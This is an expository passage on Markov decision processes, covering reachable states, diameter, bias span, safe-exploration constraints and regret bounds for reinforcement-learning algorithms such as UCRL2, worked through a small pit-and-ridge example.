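# Reachability and safe exploration in Markov decision processes: diameter and controllability

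## Markov decision processes, reachable states and three meanings of safety

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose responses are partly random. It came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. Much of the theory is about how good it is to be in a particular state. Other questions are about the environment as a whole, such as whether the agent can get from any state to any other, how long that takes, and whether it can make mistakes that no later action can undo. The answers determine how much an agent can learn by trial and error and which safety guarantees are possible.

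### States, actions and policies

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for each step, taken here to lie between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid, where the states are the robot's coordinates and the actions are the four compass directions. The action "east" usually moves the robot one square east, but sometimes its navigation fails and it ends up to the north.

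A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It can depend on the whole history and can choose actions at random. A policy that depends only on the current state is called stationary. Fixing a stationary policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a random process with no actions left to choose. A trajectory is the alternating sequence of states and actions from one run of the process.

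A small environment, the pit example, will serve throughout. It has four states.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| home | go out | field |
| field | go back | home |
| field | climb | ridge with probability 0.9, pit with probability 0.1 |
| ridge | descend | field |
| pit | any | the agent stays in the pit |

The pit is an unsafe state, meaning the designer has marked it as one the agent must avoid. It is also terminal, because every action there leaves the agent in the pit.

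### Hitting times and reach probabilities

The hitting time of a state is the number of steps until the trajectory first reaches it, or infinity if it never does. The reach probability of a set of target states is the chance that a given policy, starting from a given state, ever enters the set.

Write V(s) for the largest reach probability that any policy achieves from s. In a target state V(s) = 1. Everywhere else the agent takes the best available action and inherits the average value of wherever that action leads:

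V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summing over next states s′.

Brázdil and colleagues describe value iteration, the usual way to solve this equation. It starts with 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. With the ridge as the target, the values in the pit example converge almost immediately.

| Round | home | field | ridge | pit |
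|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Another round of updates changes nothing, so the agent can reach the ridge from home with probability at most 0.9. Some deterministic stationary policy always attains the maximum, and here it is "go out, then climb". Replacing max with min in the update gives the smallest probability of reaching a state. For the pit, this probability is 0 from home because the agent can choose not to climb.

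In larger problems the computed values approach the answer from below, and it is hard to know when to stop. Brázdil and colleagues note that, until about a decade ago, popular verification programs could stop while still far from the true value. An upper bound that converged to the same answer would solve the problem, but the obvious upper bound gets stuck above it. In the pit example, this bound starts at 1 for home, the field and the ridge, and at 0 for the pit. Each update gives home the field's value and gives the field the larger of home's value and the climb's 0.9, so both stay at 1 for ever. This happens because home and the field form an end component, a set of states in which the agent can stay for ever while still being able to move between all of them. Merging the two states into one whose only exit is the climb lowers the bound to 0.9 at the next update. The computation can then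 stop as soon as the upper and lower bounds are close enough.

From home, the agent reaches the ridge in two steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it, so the expected hitting time of the ridge is infinite. No policy avoids this, since every route to the ridge includes a climb. The pit, by contrast, has a finite expected hitting time. An agent that climbs at every opportunity takes 20 steps on average to get there from home: one to leave home, ten climbs (the last one fatal), and nine descents in between.

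### What counts as doing well

An agent receives a reward at every step, so comparing policies requires a way to combine the rewards. The average reward is the long-run mean per step. The discounted reward is a sum in which the reward at step t is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The choice between average and discounted reward matters a good deal when there is a pit.

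Suppose each action taken on the ridge gives a reward of 1, each action taken at home gives 0.1, and all others give 0. An agent in the field can walk back and forth to home for ever, averaging 0.05 a step. If it instead climbs at every opportunity, it visits the ridge nine times on average before it falls, and it gets no reward after that. Its long-run average is therefore 0, so staying down is better under average reward. With γ = 0.9, however, the expected discounted reward from the field is about 2.99 for climbing and about 0.47 for staying down. Climbing remains better until γ reaches about 0.994, where the two are equal.

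One way to understand the flip is to treat discounting as a chance of stopping. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes the standard reduction, in which a discounted MDP is equivalent to an undiscounted one that ends with probability 1 − γ at every step. At γ = 0.9, the undiscounted process lasts about ten steps on average, so an agent loses little by falling into a pit.

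Regret is the reward an optimal policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected while learning how the environment works. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compute it as T times the optimal average reward, minus the learner's total reward after T steps. Another version compares the learner's total with what the optimal policy would have collected under the same random events. Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that, under suitable assumptions, the two versions differ by no more than about √T, up to logarithmic factors. So if a learner's regret grows like √T under one version, it also does under the other.

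The usual model for tasks with a natural end is the stochastic shortest path problem, in which an agent acts until it reaches a terminal state and tries to do so at the lowest expected total cost. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, traces the problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. A policy is proper if it is sure to reach the terminal state from every starting state. If the pit is the terminal state, climbing at every opportunity is proper, while walking back and forth to home is improper. If only the ridge counts as terminal, no policy is proper, because an agent cannot leave the pit.

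Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from some state. Under these conditions, and with finitely many actions, the one-step updates converge to the optimal costs from any initial guess, and some proper policy is optimal. The condition on improper policies is easy to violate. For example, if the pit is terminal again and only climbing has a cost, walking back and forth has zero cost, so the lowest-cost policy never finishes. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, Bertsekas and Yu (2013) studied problems where the cost of a cycle can be zero or negative, and found that the updates may also fail to converge to the optimal costs.

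### How the states connect

Theorists sort MDPs by which states the agent can reach from which others.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ergodic | every policy keeps visiting every state | two rooms, where a coin toss picks the next room whatever the agent does |
| communicating | for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other | three rooms in a row with two-way doors, where the agent may also stay put |
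| weakly communicating | a closed communicating part, plus states that every policy eventually leaves for good | the same three rooms with a porch that the agent leaves at the first step and cannot re-enter |
| multichain | the general case, in which some moves may cut the agent off from other states for ever | the pit example |

Every ergodic MDP is communicating, and every communicating MDP is weakly communicating. Ergodicity is a much stronger condition than being communicating. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) explains that the ergodic condition concerns every policy, while the communicating condition concerns only some policy. The three rooms are communicating because an agent can get from any room to any other, but they are not ergodic because an agent that always stays put never leaves its room.

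Terminology varies across the literature. Many authors call an MDP unichain if each stationary policy has a single set of recurring states, regardless of the starting state, and multichain otherwise. (The set may differ from one policy to another.) *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that, under this usage, a communicating MDP may be either. The three-room example would be multichain, because each room is a separate recurring set under the policy of staying put. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use "ergodic" for what the table calls communicating. The terms here have the meanings given in the table.

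The pit example is not communicating because no policy leads from the pit to any other state. It is not weakly communicating either, because some policies keep the agent in home and field forever. In a weakly communicating MDP, the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting state. In the pit example, with the rewards used above, it is 0.05 from home and 0 from the pit.

An MDP's class depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. If the pit gains an exit to home that opens with probability 0.001 at each step, the MDP becomes communicating. The agent then reaches the ridge with probability 1, since it can always try again, and the expected hitting time from home falls from infinity to about 113 steps. Escaping the pit still takes 1,000 steps on average. The class doesn't show how long such journeys take, so the next section covers the diameter,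 which measures the slowest one.

An MDP can also fail to be communicating without containing anything dangerous. A broadly defined state space will often include states the agent can never reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives two examples from standard test problems. In the video game Breakout, a wall with a hole in its middle is a valid image, but no sequence of play produces it from an intact wall. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the usual state space pairs every position with every speed, but some of those pairs are physically impossible to reach.

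### Three meanings of "safe"

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of writing a safety requirement into an MDP. Three meanings of "safe" matter most for questions about reachability, and what counts as safe in a given environment can depend on which one is used.

The strictest meaning of safety is that the agent never enters an unsafe state, so the probability of reaching one is exactly zero. In the pit example, this rules out climbing and therefore the ridge. Wachi and colleagues associate such requirements with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where a violation is unacceptable even while the agent is learning. But there may be no policy that meets the requirement. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that in most environments some very unlucky sequence of events can break the system whatever the agent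 does. Where such a policy does exist, the states from which the agent can avoid unsafe states forever form the safe set, which a later section shows how to compute.

"Safe" can also mean that the agent enters an unsafe state with the smallest achievable probability. In a finite MDP some policy always attains this minimum, and where the minimum is zero, this meaning agrees with the strict one. The two differ if the ridge is terminal too and the agent is required to finish. Every proper policy then has to climb, and falls into the pit with probability 0.1. An agent that climbs is safe in this second sense but not in the strict one. If half of all climbs failed, a policy that falls half the time would still count as safe. A later section covers controllability, which measures how far the choice of policy changes this probability. A designer can instead set a tolerable probability and allow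 anything below it, but Wachi and colleagues describe that constraint as quite hard to handle directly, and most methods approximate it.

The most widely used meaning of safety is a limit on expected cost. A constrained MDP adds a cost for each step to the ordinary model, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit. This approach is popular partly because costs add up over time just as rewards do, so an algorithm can multiply the cost by a weight, subtract it from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP, adjusting the weight until the policy meets the limit.

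A budget limits the probability of an accident, though sometimes only loosely. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most this number and can be much smaller. In a 100-step run of the pit example, an agent might climb once, at the first opportunity, and afterwards stay between home and field. It falls with probability 0.1, but a fall means 99 steps in the pit, so the expected cost is 9.9. A budget of 0.1, chosen to cap the risk of falling at 0.1, would forbid this policy even though it meets that cap. The same budget allows an agent to wait and climb at the last step, when a fall costs only 1, so it delays the risk without reducing it.

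*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the chance of an accident over steps 0 to T at or below δ by constraining an expected total. Each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/(T+1) to the total, each safe step subtracts δ/(T+1), and the expected total must be at most zero. The total equals the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and the chance of an accident can't exceed that number. Discounting adds an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. A policy can also keep the chance of an accident below δ without meeting this constraint, as the climber example shows.

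Over an infinite run, with cost averaged per step, the mismatch disappears for a state like the pit. An agent that falls spends essentially all of its time there, so its expected long-run share of time in the pit equals its probability of ever falling. But the way the states connect now makes the problem harder for algorithms. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proved that in every weakly communicating constrained MDP with a policy within budget, there is a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint for which the best penalized value over stationary policies equals the best reward achievable within the budget. The paper leaves multichain MDPs open, and its proof relies on a policy that settles into a single set of states, which a multichain MDP need not have.

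The pit example shows how pricing can fail there. Suppose the pit gives a reward of 1 per step, everything else gives 0, and the agent may spend at most 5% of long-run time in the pit. A stationary policy that climbs with any positive probability will keep climbing until it falls, which happens eventually with probability 1. A stationary policy can therefore stay within the limit only by never climbing, so its average reward is 0, whereas pricing gives 0.05. An agent with memory can achieve 0.05 by tossing a fair coin once, climbing once if it lands heads, and never climbing again, which makes its overall probability of falling 0.05.

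### Why learning theory and safety theory start apart

An MDP that contains an unsafe state with no exit can't be communicating, because no policy leads from that state back to safety. Theory that assumes a communicating MDP therefore excludes the inescapable unsafe states that other theory allows.

Theorems about learning usually assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Jaksch and colleagues argue that interesting regret bounds seem to require a finite diameter, which is equivalent to the MDP being communicating. A learner has to try actions that may turn out badly, and the bound has to include the time it takes to recover. Moldovan and Abbeel object that authors present finite diameter as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own, and most physical systems would break before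 an algorithm that relies on the assumption had explored them properly. Work on safety considers failures that the agent can't undo, so it can't use guarantees that assume recovery is always possible.

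## How diameter bounds the cost of learning

Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter to measure how long recovery from a mistake can take. For each pair of states s and s′, consider the policy that gets from s to s′ in the fewest steps on average. The diameter D is the longest of these average times:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies π of E[steps from s to s′ under π] ).

Each pair can have its own policy. Rewards play no part, so D depends only on the transition probabilities. (The termination diameter, which a later section uses to set penalties for unsafe states, is a different quantity. It concerns the slowest policy that is sure to finish, whereas D concerns the fastest.)

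### The diameter of the pit example

The pit example has infinite diameter unless the pit has an exit. Suppose a ladder in the pit takes the agent home with probability q at each step. For q = 0.01, the fastest trips take the following average numbers of steps.

| From | to home | to field | to ridge | to pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | – | 1 | 13.3 | 20 |
| field | 1 | – | 12.3 | 19 |
| ridge | 2 | 1 | – | 20 |
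| pit | 100 | 101 | 113.3 | – |

The longest trip is from the pit to the ridge, so D is about 113. Getting out of the pit takes 100 steps, and going from home to the ridge takes another 13.3, mostly because one climb in ten puts the agent back in the pit. For a general q, the trip from pit to ridge takes (10/9)·(1/q + 2) steps, so D grows like 1/q as q falls. At q = 0.001, D is about 1,113.

If the ladder works more than once in 16 steps, the longest trip is the one into the pit, which takes 20 steps from home or from the ridge however reliable the ladder is. D includes this trip even though no sensible agent would try to make it, which is one reason bounds based on D can be pessimistic.

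A large MDP can't have a very small diameter. If transitions are deterministic, an agent with A actions can reach at most A^k states in exactly k steps, so most of the S states are roughly log_A S steps away or further. Jaksch and colleagues proved that D is at least log_A S − 3 in every MDP with two or more actions, including those with random transitions. With a million states and two actions, this bound is about 17 steps. Random transitions can reduce the diameter slightly. With four states and two actions, a deterministic MDP has a diameter of at least 2, but they found one with random transitions whose diameter is 1.5. D has no upper limit, since a single state that is hard to reach or leave can make it arbitrarily large.

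### How UCRL2 learns

Jaksch and colleagues analysed an algorithm called UCRL2. It takes as input the number of states and actions and a tolerated failure probability δ, and has to learn everything else, including D. It works in episodes, and each episode has four steps.

1. For each state s and action a, count the number of times N that the agent has tried a in s. Compute the average reward and how often each next state followed.
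2. Put a confidence region around these averages. At time t, the region contains every mean reward within √(7·log(2SAt/δ) / 2N) of the observed one, and every set of transition probabilities whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most √(14·S·log(2At/δ) / N).
3. Among all the MDPs that fit inside these regions, find the one with the highest achievable average reward, and a policy that is nearly optimal for it.
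4. Follow that policy until, for some state and action, the number of visits during the episode equals the number before it. Then start a new episode.

UCRL2's confidence regions are wide. Suppose a million steps have passed, with S = 20, A = 10 and δ = 0.05. An action must have been tried about 1,400 times for the radius of its transition region to fall below 2, the largest possible difference between two probability distributions on this measure. With fewer trials, the region contains every possible distribution, including one in which the action leads straight to the best state in the environment.

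Choosing the most favourable plausible MDP applies the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the optimistic guess is right, the policy does well, and if it's wrong, the agent visits the places where it was wrong and collects the data that correct it.

There are infinitely many plausible MDPs, so UCRL2 can't check them one by one. It uses a method called extended value iteration, which treats the choice of plausible transition probabilities as part of the action. Starting from u₀ = 0, each round computes

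u_{i+1}(s) = max over a of { r̃(s, a) + max over plausible p of Σ p(s′)·u_i(s′) },

where r̃(s, a) is the highest plausible reward. The inner maximum has a simple solution. The algorithm ranks the states by their current value, adds half the radius to the probability of the best state, and takes the same amount away from the worst ones. Suppose the agent has seen climbs succeed 90% of the time and the radius is 0.1. With the ridge ranked best and the pit worst, it plans as if climbs succeeded 95% of the time. A round takes on the order of S²A operations, and the rounds stop once all the states' values are rising by nearly the same amount.

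The doubling rule in step 4 limits UCRL2 to S·A·log₂(8T/SA) episodes in T steps, which is about 4,400 for 20 states, 10 actions and 100 million steps. This limit matters because each change of policy can add as much as D to the regret in the proof.

### Why D enters the proof

With high probability, the true MDP lies in the confidence region. UCRL2 selects the most favourable MDP in that region, so when the region contains the true MDP, the average reward UCRL2 computes for its policy is at least the true optimum, apart from a small numerical error. Its regret in an episode is therefore at most the amount by which it overestimates the policy's reward.

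A small part of the overestimate comes from the rewards. The rest comes from putting too much probability on good next states, and its size depends on the range of the values u, which is the gap between the best and worst states. Jaksch and colleagues showed that this range is at most D. The plausible MDPs include the true one, so an agent in the worst state could travel to the best state in at most D steps on average and carry on from there. It gives up at most 1 unit of reward per step of travel, so the worst state's value is at most D below the best state's.

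The rest of the proof adds up the errors. Ignoring logarithms, the radius is about √(S/N), so each visit to a state and action adds roughly D·√(S/N) to the regret. The sum of 1/√N over all visits is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly over the S·A pairs, which makes it of order √(SAT). Multiplying by D·√S gives a regret bound of order D·S·√(AT).

### The upper and lower bounds in numbers

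The full theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, from any starting state and for every T > 1, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)).

Jaksch and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. For any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20·log_A S, and any T of at least D·S·A, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the expected regret is at least

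0.015·√(D·S·A·T).

With S = 20, A = 10, D = 50 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound stays above T until about 3.4 × 10¹¹ steps, which is more than 10,000 years at one step per second. Until then it carries no information, because rewards are at most 1 per step and regret therefore can't exceed T. At T = 10⁸, the upper bound is about 5 billion, fifty times the maximum possible total reward, and the lower bound is 15,000, or 0.00015 per step. The true value could be anywhere in between, so for an environment of this size the bounds are more informative about how regret grows than about how large it is.

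The form of the lower bound comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. With B machines, the unavoidable regret grows like √(BT). An MDP has S·A state-action pairs to test instead, and each test can take about D steps, which suggests that regret grows like √(DSAT).

The construction makes this precise. It starts from an MDP with two states, one that pays nothing and one that pays 1 per step. Every action in the unpaid state leads to the paid state with probability 4/D, except for a single good action that has a slightly higher chance. The agent falls back from the paid state with probability 4/D, whatever it does. The full MDP joins S/2 copies of this pair in a tree, and only one copy contains the good action. With the numbers above there are 10 copies with 4 candidate actions each. For T = 10⁸, 39 of the 40 candidates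 succeed with probability 0.08 and the good one with probability about 0.080036. A learner needs a very large number of trials to tell these apart, and meanwhile it loses a little reward on every wrong choice. (The printed proof ends with D/4, S/2 and roughly A/2 in place of D, S and A, which for these numbers gives about 3,400 and not 15,000. The rate of growth is the same.)

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the upper bound is √(DS) times the lower bound. Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right powers of D and S, and asked whether a smaller quantity could replace D.

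### Bias span

The smaller quantity is the bias span. The bias h(s) of a state is the total reward an agent gains or loses, relative to the long-run average, because it starts in s. If ρ is the optimal average reward, the biases satisfy

h(s) + ρ = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·h(s′) ].

The bias span H is the largest bias minus the smallest. It is the most that an agent acting optimally can lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one.

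When the ladder in the pit example works 1% of the time and the rewards are still 1 on the ridge and 0.1 at home, the best policy is to climb at every opportunity, which earns about 0.076 per step. If we set the bias of the pit to 0, the equation gives biases of 7.58 for home, 7.56 for the field and 8.48 for the ridge. So H is 8.48, while D is 113.

In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) proved an inequality that explains the difference. An agent in a bad state can travel to a good one and then act optimally, losing at most ρ per step on the way, where ρ is the average reward it would otherwise have earned. The difference in bias between two states is therefore at most ρ times the expected travel time. In the example this limit is 0.076 × 113, or about 8.6, only slightly above the true value of H. Since ρ is at most 1, H never exceeds D.

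Only trips to the state with the highest bias matter in this argument, so H can be finite when D is not. An example from Bartlett and Tewari, slightly simplified here, has two states. The agent earns 0.99 per step in the first state and leaves it with probability 0.1 at each step. It then stays in the second state forever and earns 1 per step. An agent that starts in the first state earns 0.01 less per step for ten steps on average, so H is 0.1. D is infinite because the agent can never return to the first state, but it has no reason to return because it would earn less there.

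Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm, REGAL, builds nearly the same confidence region as UCRL2 but penalises plausible MDPs with a large bias span. This stops the learner from choosing an MDP where one distant state is worth a huge amount. Its regret is of order H·S·√(AT), and it also covers weakly communicating MDPs. However, to get this guarantee from a version it could in principle run, a learner needs an upper bound on H in advance, and nobody knew an efficient way to carry out the optimisation. Bartlett and Tewari removed the need to know H, but this added a factor of √S to the regret bound.

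### How the gap closed

*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) reduced the regret bound to order √(HSAT). Since H is at most D, this gives √(DSAT) for every communicating MDP, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and confirms the conjecture. The method estimates differences in bias from the agent's own trajectories. If the agent acts optimally between leaving s and reaching s′, the reward it collects on the way, minus ρ for each step, is an unbiased estimate of h(s) − h(s′). The agent doesn't always act optimally and doesn't know ρ, but a cruder regret bound limits the error. These estimates rule out many MDPs that would remain in UCRL2's set of plausible MDPs. Like REGAL, the method needs an upper bound on H and has no efficient implementation.

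*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) removed both drawbacks. Its algorithm, PMEVI-DT, also collects evidence about the biases and uses it to correct the values after each round of extended value iteration, but it runs in polynomial time and needs no prior knowledge of H. Earlier researchers had tried to reach the lower bound by refining the confidence region. Boone and Zhang found that the choice of region hardly matters once the algorithm uses the bias information, so UCRL2's region is good enough.

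However, PMEVI-DT's bound has a second term that grows like T^(9/20), almost as fast as √T, with much larger powers of S and A in front. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) calculate in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that the algorithm matches the optimal rate only after about H¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰ steps. With 20 states, 10 actions and H = 50, that is around 10⁸⁹ steps.

The paper's algorithm, FOCUS, needs about H·S³·A steps when H is given, or 4 million in the same example. It adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions and uses H to cap the range of values. Its regret also depends on how random the environment is. In a deterministic MDP, the regret barely grows with T, whereas earlier guarantees still grew like √T.

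| Algorithm | Order of regret | Needs H? | Efficient? | Steps until the optimal rate (S = 20, A = 10, H = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues | D·S·√(AT) | no | yes | never |
| REGAL, Bartlett and Tewari | H·S·√(AT) | yes | no | never |
| EBF, Zhang and Ji | √(HSAT) | yes | no | 5 × 10²³ |
| PMEVI-DT, Boone and Zhang | √(HSAT) | no | yes | 10⁸⁹ |
| FOCUS, Zamir and colleagues | √(HSAT) | yes, in this version | yes | 4 × 10⁶ |

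The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, and "never" means that the proven bound doesn't reach the optimal rate.

Zamir and colleagues also proved that not knowing H unavoidably increases regret. With H known, the part of their regret bound that doesn't grow with √T is of order H·S²·A. Without it, no algorithm can get that part below order H²·S·A, and a second version of FOCUS achieves H²·S³·A. The increase is roughly a factor of H and matters mostly early in learning.

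### Regret in a single environment

The √T bounds apply to the worst MDP for each T. In the lower-bound construction, the advantage of the good action shrinks as T grows, so the learner never has enough time to identify that action with confidence. For a fixed MDP, regret can grow much more slowly with T. Jaksch and colleagues showed that UCRL2's expected regret is at most about 34²·D²·S²·A·log(T)/g plus a constant, where g is the gap in average reward between the best policy and the next best.

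Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, found the smallest multiple of log T at which regret can grow in each communicating MDP. Earlier results mostly covered ergodic MDPs, where the agent keeps visiting every state whatever it does. The new bound applies to every learner whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in all the MDPs under consideration. Without this condition, a learner could get zero regret in one MDP by always assuming it was in that MDP.

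One example has ten states arranged in two connected circles of five. The rewards are noisy and average 2 per step on the inner circle and 1 on the outer one. A learner soon finds that the inner circle looks better, but in another possible environment the inner circle is identical and the outer one averages 2.1. Only visits to the outer circle can distinguish the two environments, so the learner has to keep returning to it, and the number of visits grows like log T.

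A gambler can pull any lever at any time, but a learner in an MDP has to reach a state before it can test the actions there. For example, it has to pass through the third state of the outer circle to test the fourth. Boone and Maillard therefore constrain how often the learner explores each state and action, so that the expected number of arrivals in each state equals the number of departures. The constant K in their bound is the lowest regret of any exploration plan that meets this condition and gathers enough evidence against every misleading alternative. D doesn't appear in the formula, which counts the regret from the journeys the plan needs. These may be much shorter than the worst journey in the environment.

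Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, gave an algorithm that achieves this bound, with regret K·log T plus terms that grow more slowly. The algorithm estimates K as it learns and uses the corresponding exploration plan. K can jump when the transition probabilities change by a tiny amount, so Boone smoothed the calculation. K is also hard to compute. Boone and Maillard proved that even checking whether a given plan gathers enough evidence is coNP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large problems. The guarantee holds as T goes to infinity, so it doesn't give the number of steps after which a learner benefits.

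### Learning from a simulator

A learner doesn't have to travel between states if it can query a simulator at any state and action. The question is then how many samples it needs to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settled this up to constant factors. For MDPs with diameter at most D, the number of samples is of order

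S·A·D·log(SA/δ)/ε²,

and for weakly communicating MDPs with bias span at most H (where H is at least 1), it is of order

S·A·H·log(SA/δ)/ε².

They proved matching lower bounds for learners that decide in advance how many samples to take from each state and action. For learners that choose each sample based on earlier results, the best lower bound in their comparison has log(1/δ) instead of log(SA/δ), so adaptive sampling could still save a logarithmic factor.

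The simplest available method achieves the diameter bound. The learner samples every state-action pair the same number of times, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP. The learner doesn't need to know D. To achieve the span bound, the learner solves a discounted version of this estimated MDP and has to know H to choose the discount factor.

D matters even when a simulator lets the learner collect data without travelling between states. As in the proof for UCRL2, an error in the transition probabilities matters in proportion to the difference in value between good and bad states, and D limits that difference. The policy learned from the simulator will still have to make long journeys between states when it is used.

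With S = 20, A = 10, D = 50, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the diameter formula gives about 8 million samples, ignoring constants. With the theorem's constants included, the guarantee requires about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples. UCRL2's average loss per step is guaranteed to be below 0.1 only after about 4 × 10¹³ steps, but this is a somewhat different target because UCRL2 also has to earn reward while it learns.

### Why H is hard to estimate

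The span bound is better than the diameter bound whenever H is much smaller than D, so estimating H first would help. However, *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) proves that no function of S, A and H bounds the number of samples needed to estimate H, even with a simulator.

The example has three states and two actions. One policy earns 1/2 per step in a state that is easy to reach from anywhere. The other earns R per step in a state that is hard to reach, where each attempt succeeds with probability p. If R is slightly below 1/2, the easy policy is optimal and H is 1/2. If R is slightly above 1/2, the other policy is optimal and H is R·(1 + p)/p, because starting in the wrong place now means a long wait. With p = 0.001, H jumps from 0.5 to about 500 as R crosses 1/2. To estimate H, a learner has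 to determine whether R is above or below 1/2, and R can be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

The diameter doesn't depend on rewards, so it doesn't jump in this way. Tuynman and colleagues give a procedure that, with high probability, returns a number between D and 4D after about D²·(S + log(1/δ)) samples of each state-action pair. They use this number as an upper bound on H. For small ε, the total number of samples is of order S·A·D/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

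*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) gives an algorithm that achieves the span-based rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing or estimating H. The algorithm tries a range of discount factors, computes a guaranteed minimum performance for each resulting policy, and keeps the policy with the best guarantee. This is consistent with the impossibility result because, when R is within ε of 1/2 in the three-state example, both policies are good enough, so the learner can choose either one without finding out which is optimal or what H is.

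### When the learner has to walk

Without a simulator, a small H no longer ensures that a learner can find a good policy quickly. Tuynman and colleagues describe an MDP in which the agent earns reward only in a home state. At each step there, it has a tiny chance of slipping into a second state, from which only one exact sequence of actions leads back. An optimal policy includes this sequence and returns quickly, so H is at most S. A learner can't discover the sequence until it has slipped, and slips are so rare that D is at least A^(S−1)/(16ε). The learner needs a number of steps of the same order. With 20 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.1, D is at least 6 × 10¹⁸, while H is at most 20.

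This fits with regret bounds that depend on H, because a learner waiting at home loses almost nothing, so its regret is low even though it doesn't know what to do after a slip. Low regret therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner has found a good long-run policy. Tuynman and colleagues show that there is no simple way to turn a low-regret algorithm into one that can stop and return a reliable policy. For learners that can reach states only by following transitions, they give an algorithm that needs on the order of S·A·D²/ε² steps when ε is small, and leave open whether one factor of D can be removed.

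### Optimism needs a way back

An optimistic learner tries whatever it knows least about, because favourable outcomes are hardest to rule out there. In the pit example, UCRL2 with δ = 0.05 needs about 160 climbs before its confidence region excludes any outcome of climbing at all. During those climbs it falls about 16 times on average. With a ladder that works 1% of the time, getting out of the pit takes about 1,600 steps in total, which the learner makes up for later.

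Without the ladder, D is infinite. The chance of surviving 160 climbs is about one in 20 million, so the agent will almost certainly be in the pit long before it has enough data to show that climbing may be a bad choice. D is also infinite when the listed states include some that the agent can never reach. UCRL2 then keeps assuming that such a state gives the maximum reward and that some action might lead there, and it can fail to find an optimal policy for that reason alone. Fruit and colleagues addressed this problem with a modified algorithm called TUCRL. In both cases, the argument that limited the loss from optimism no longer holds, because it assumed the agent could get from the worst state to the best one in D steps.

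## What cannot be learned when some states cannot be reached or cannot be left

The two causes of an infinite diameter create different problems for a learner. It may never stop looking for states it can't reach, while a single mistake can put it in states it can't leave, which limits what it can do and learn from then on.

### Impossible or merely rare

Suppose the designer of the three-room environment lists a fourth state, a cellar that no door leads to. A learner that has never entered the cellar can't tell whether it is impossible to reach or only rarely reached. After four million steps, a million of them through one door, UCRL2's confidence region (with δ = 0.05) still includes models in which that door leads to the cellar up to about 1.7% of the time.

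Because the criterion is average reward, that small chance determines which policy looks best. If the cellar gave a reward of 1 per step for ever, an agent that kept trying the door would get there after about 60 attempts and would then earn the highest possible average. UCRL2 plans optimistically, so it rates some policy that searches for the cellar above the best policy it knows. Fruit and colleagues explain that it keeps trying different policies in search of one that reaches the cellar. Each attempt shrinks the confidence region, but no number of attempts rules out reaching the cellar, so the learner keeps losing reward and its regret grows in proportion to T.

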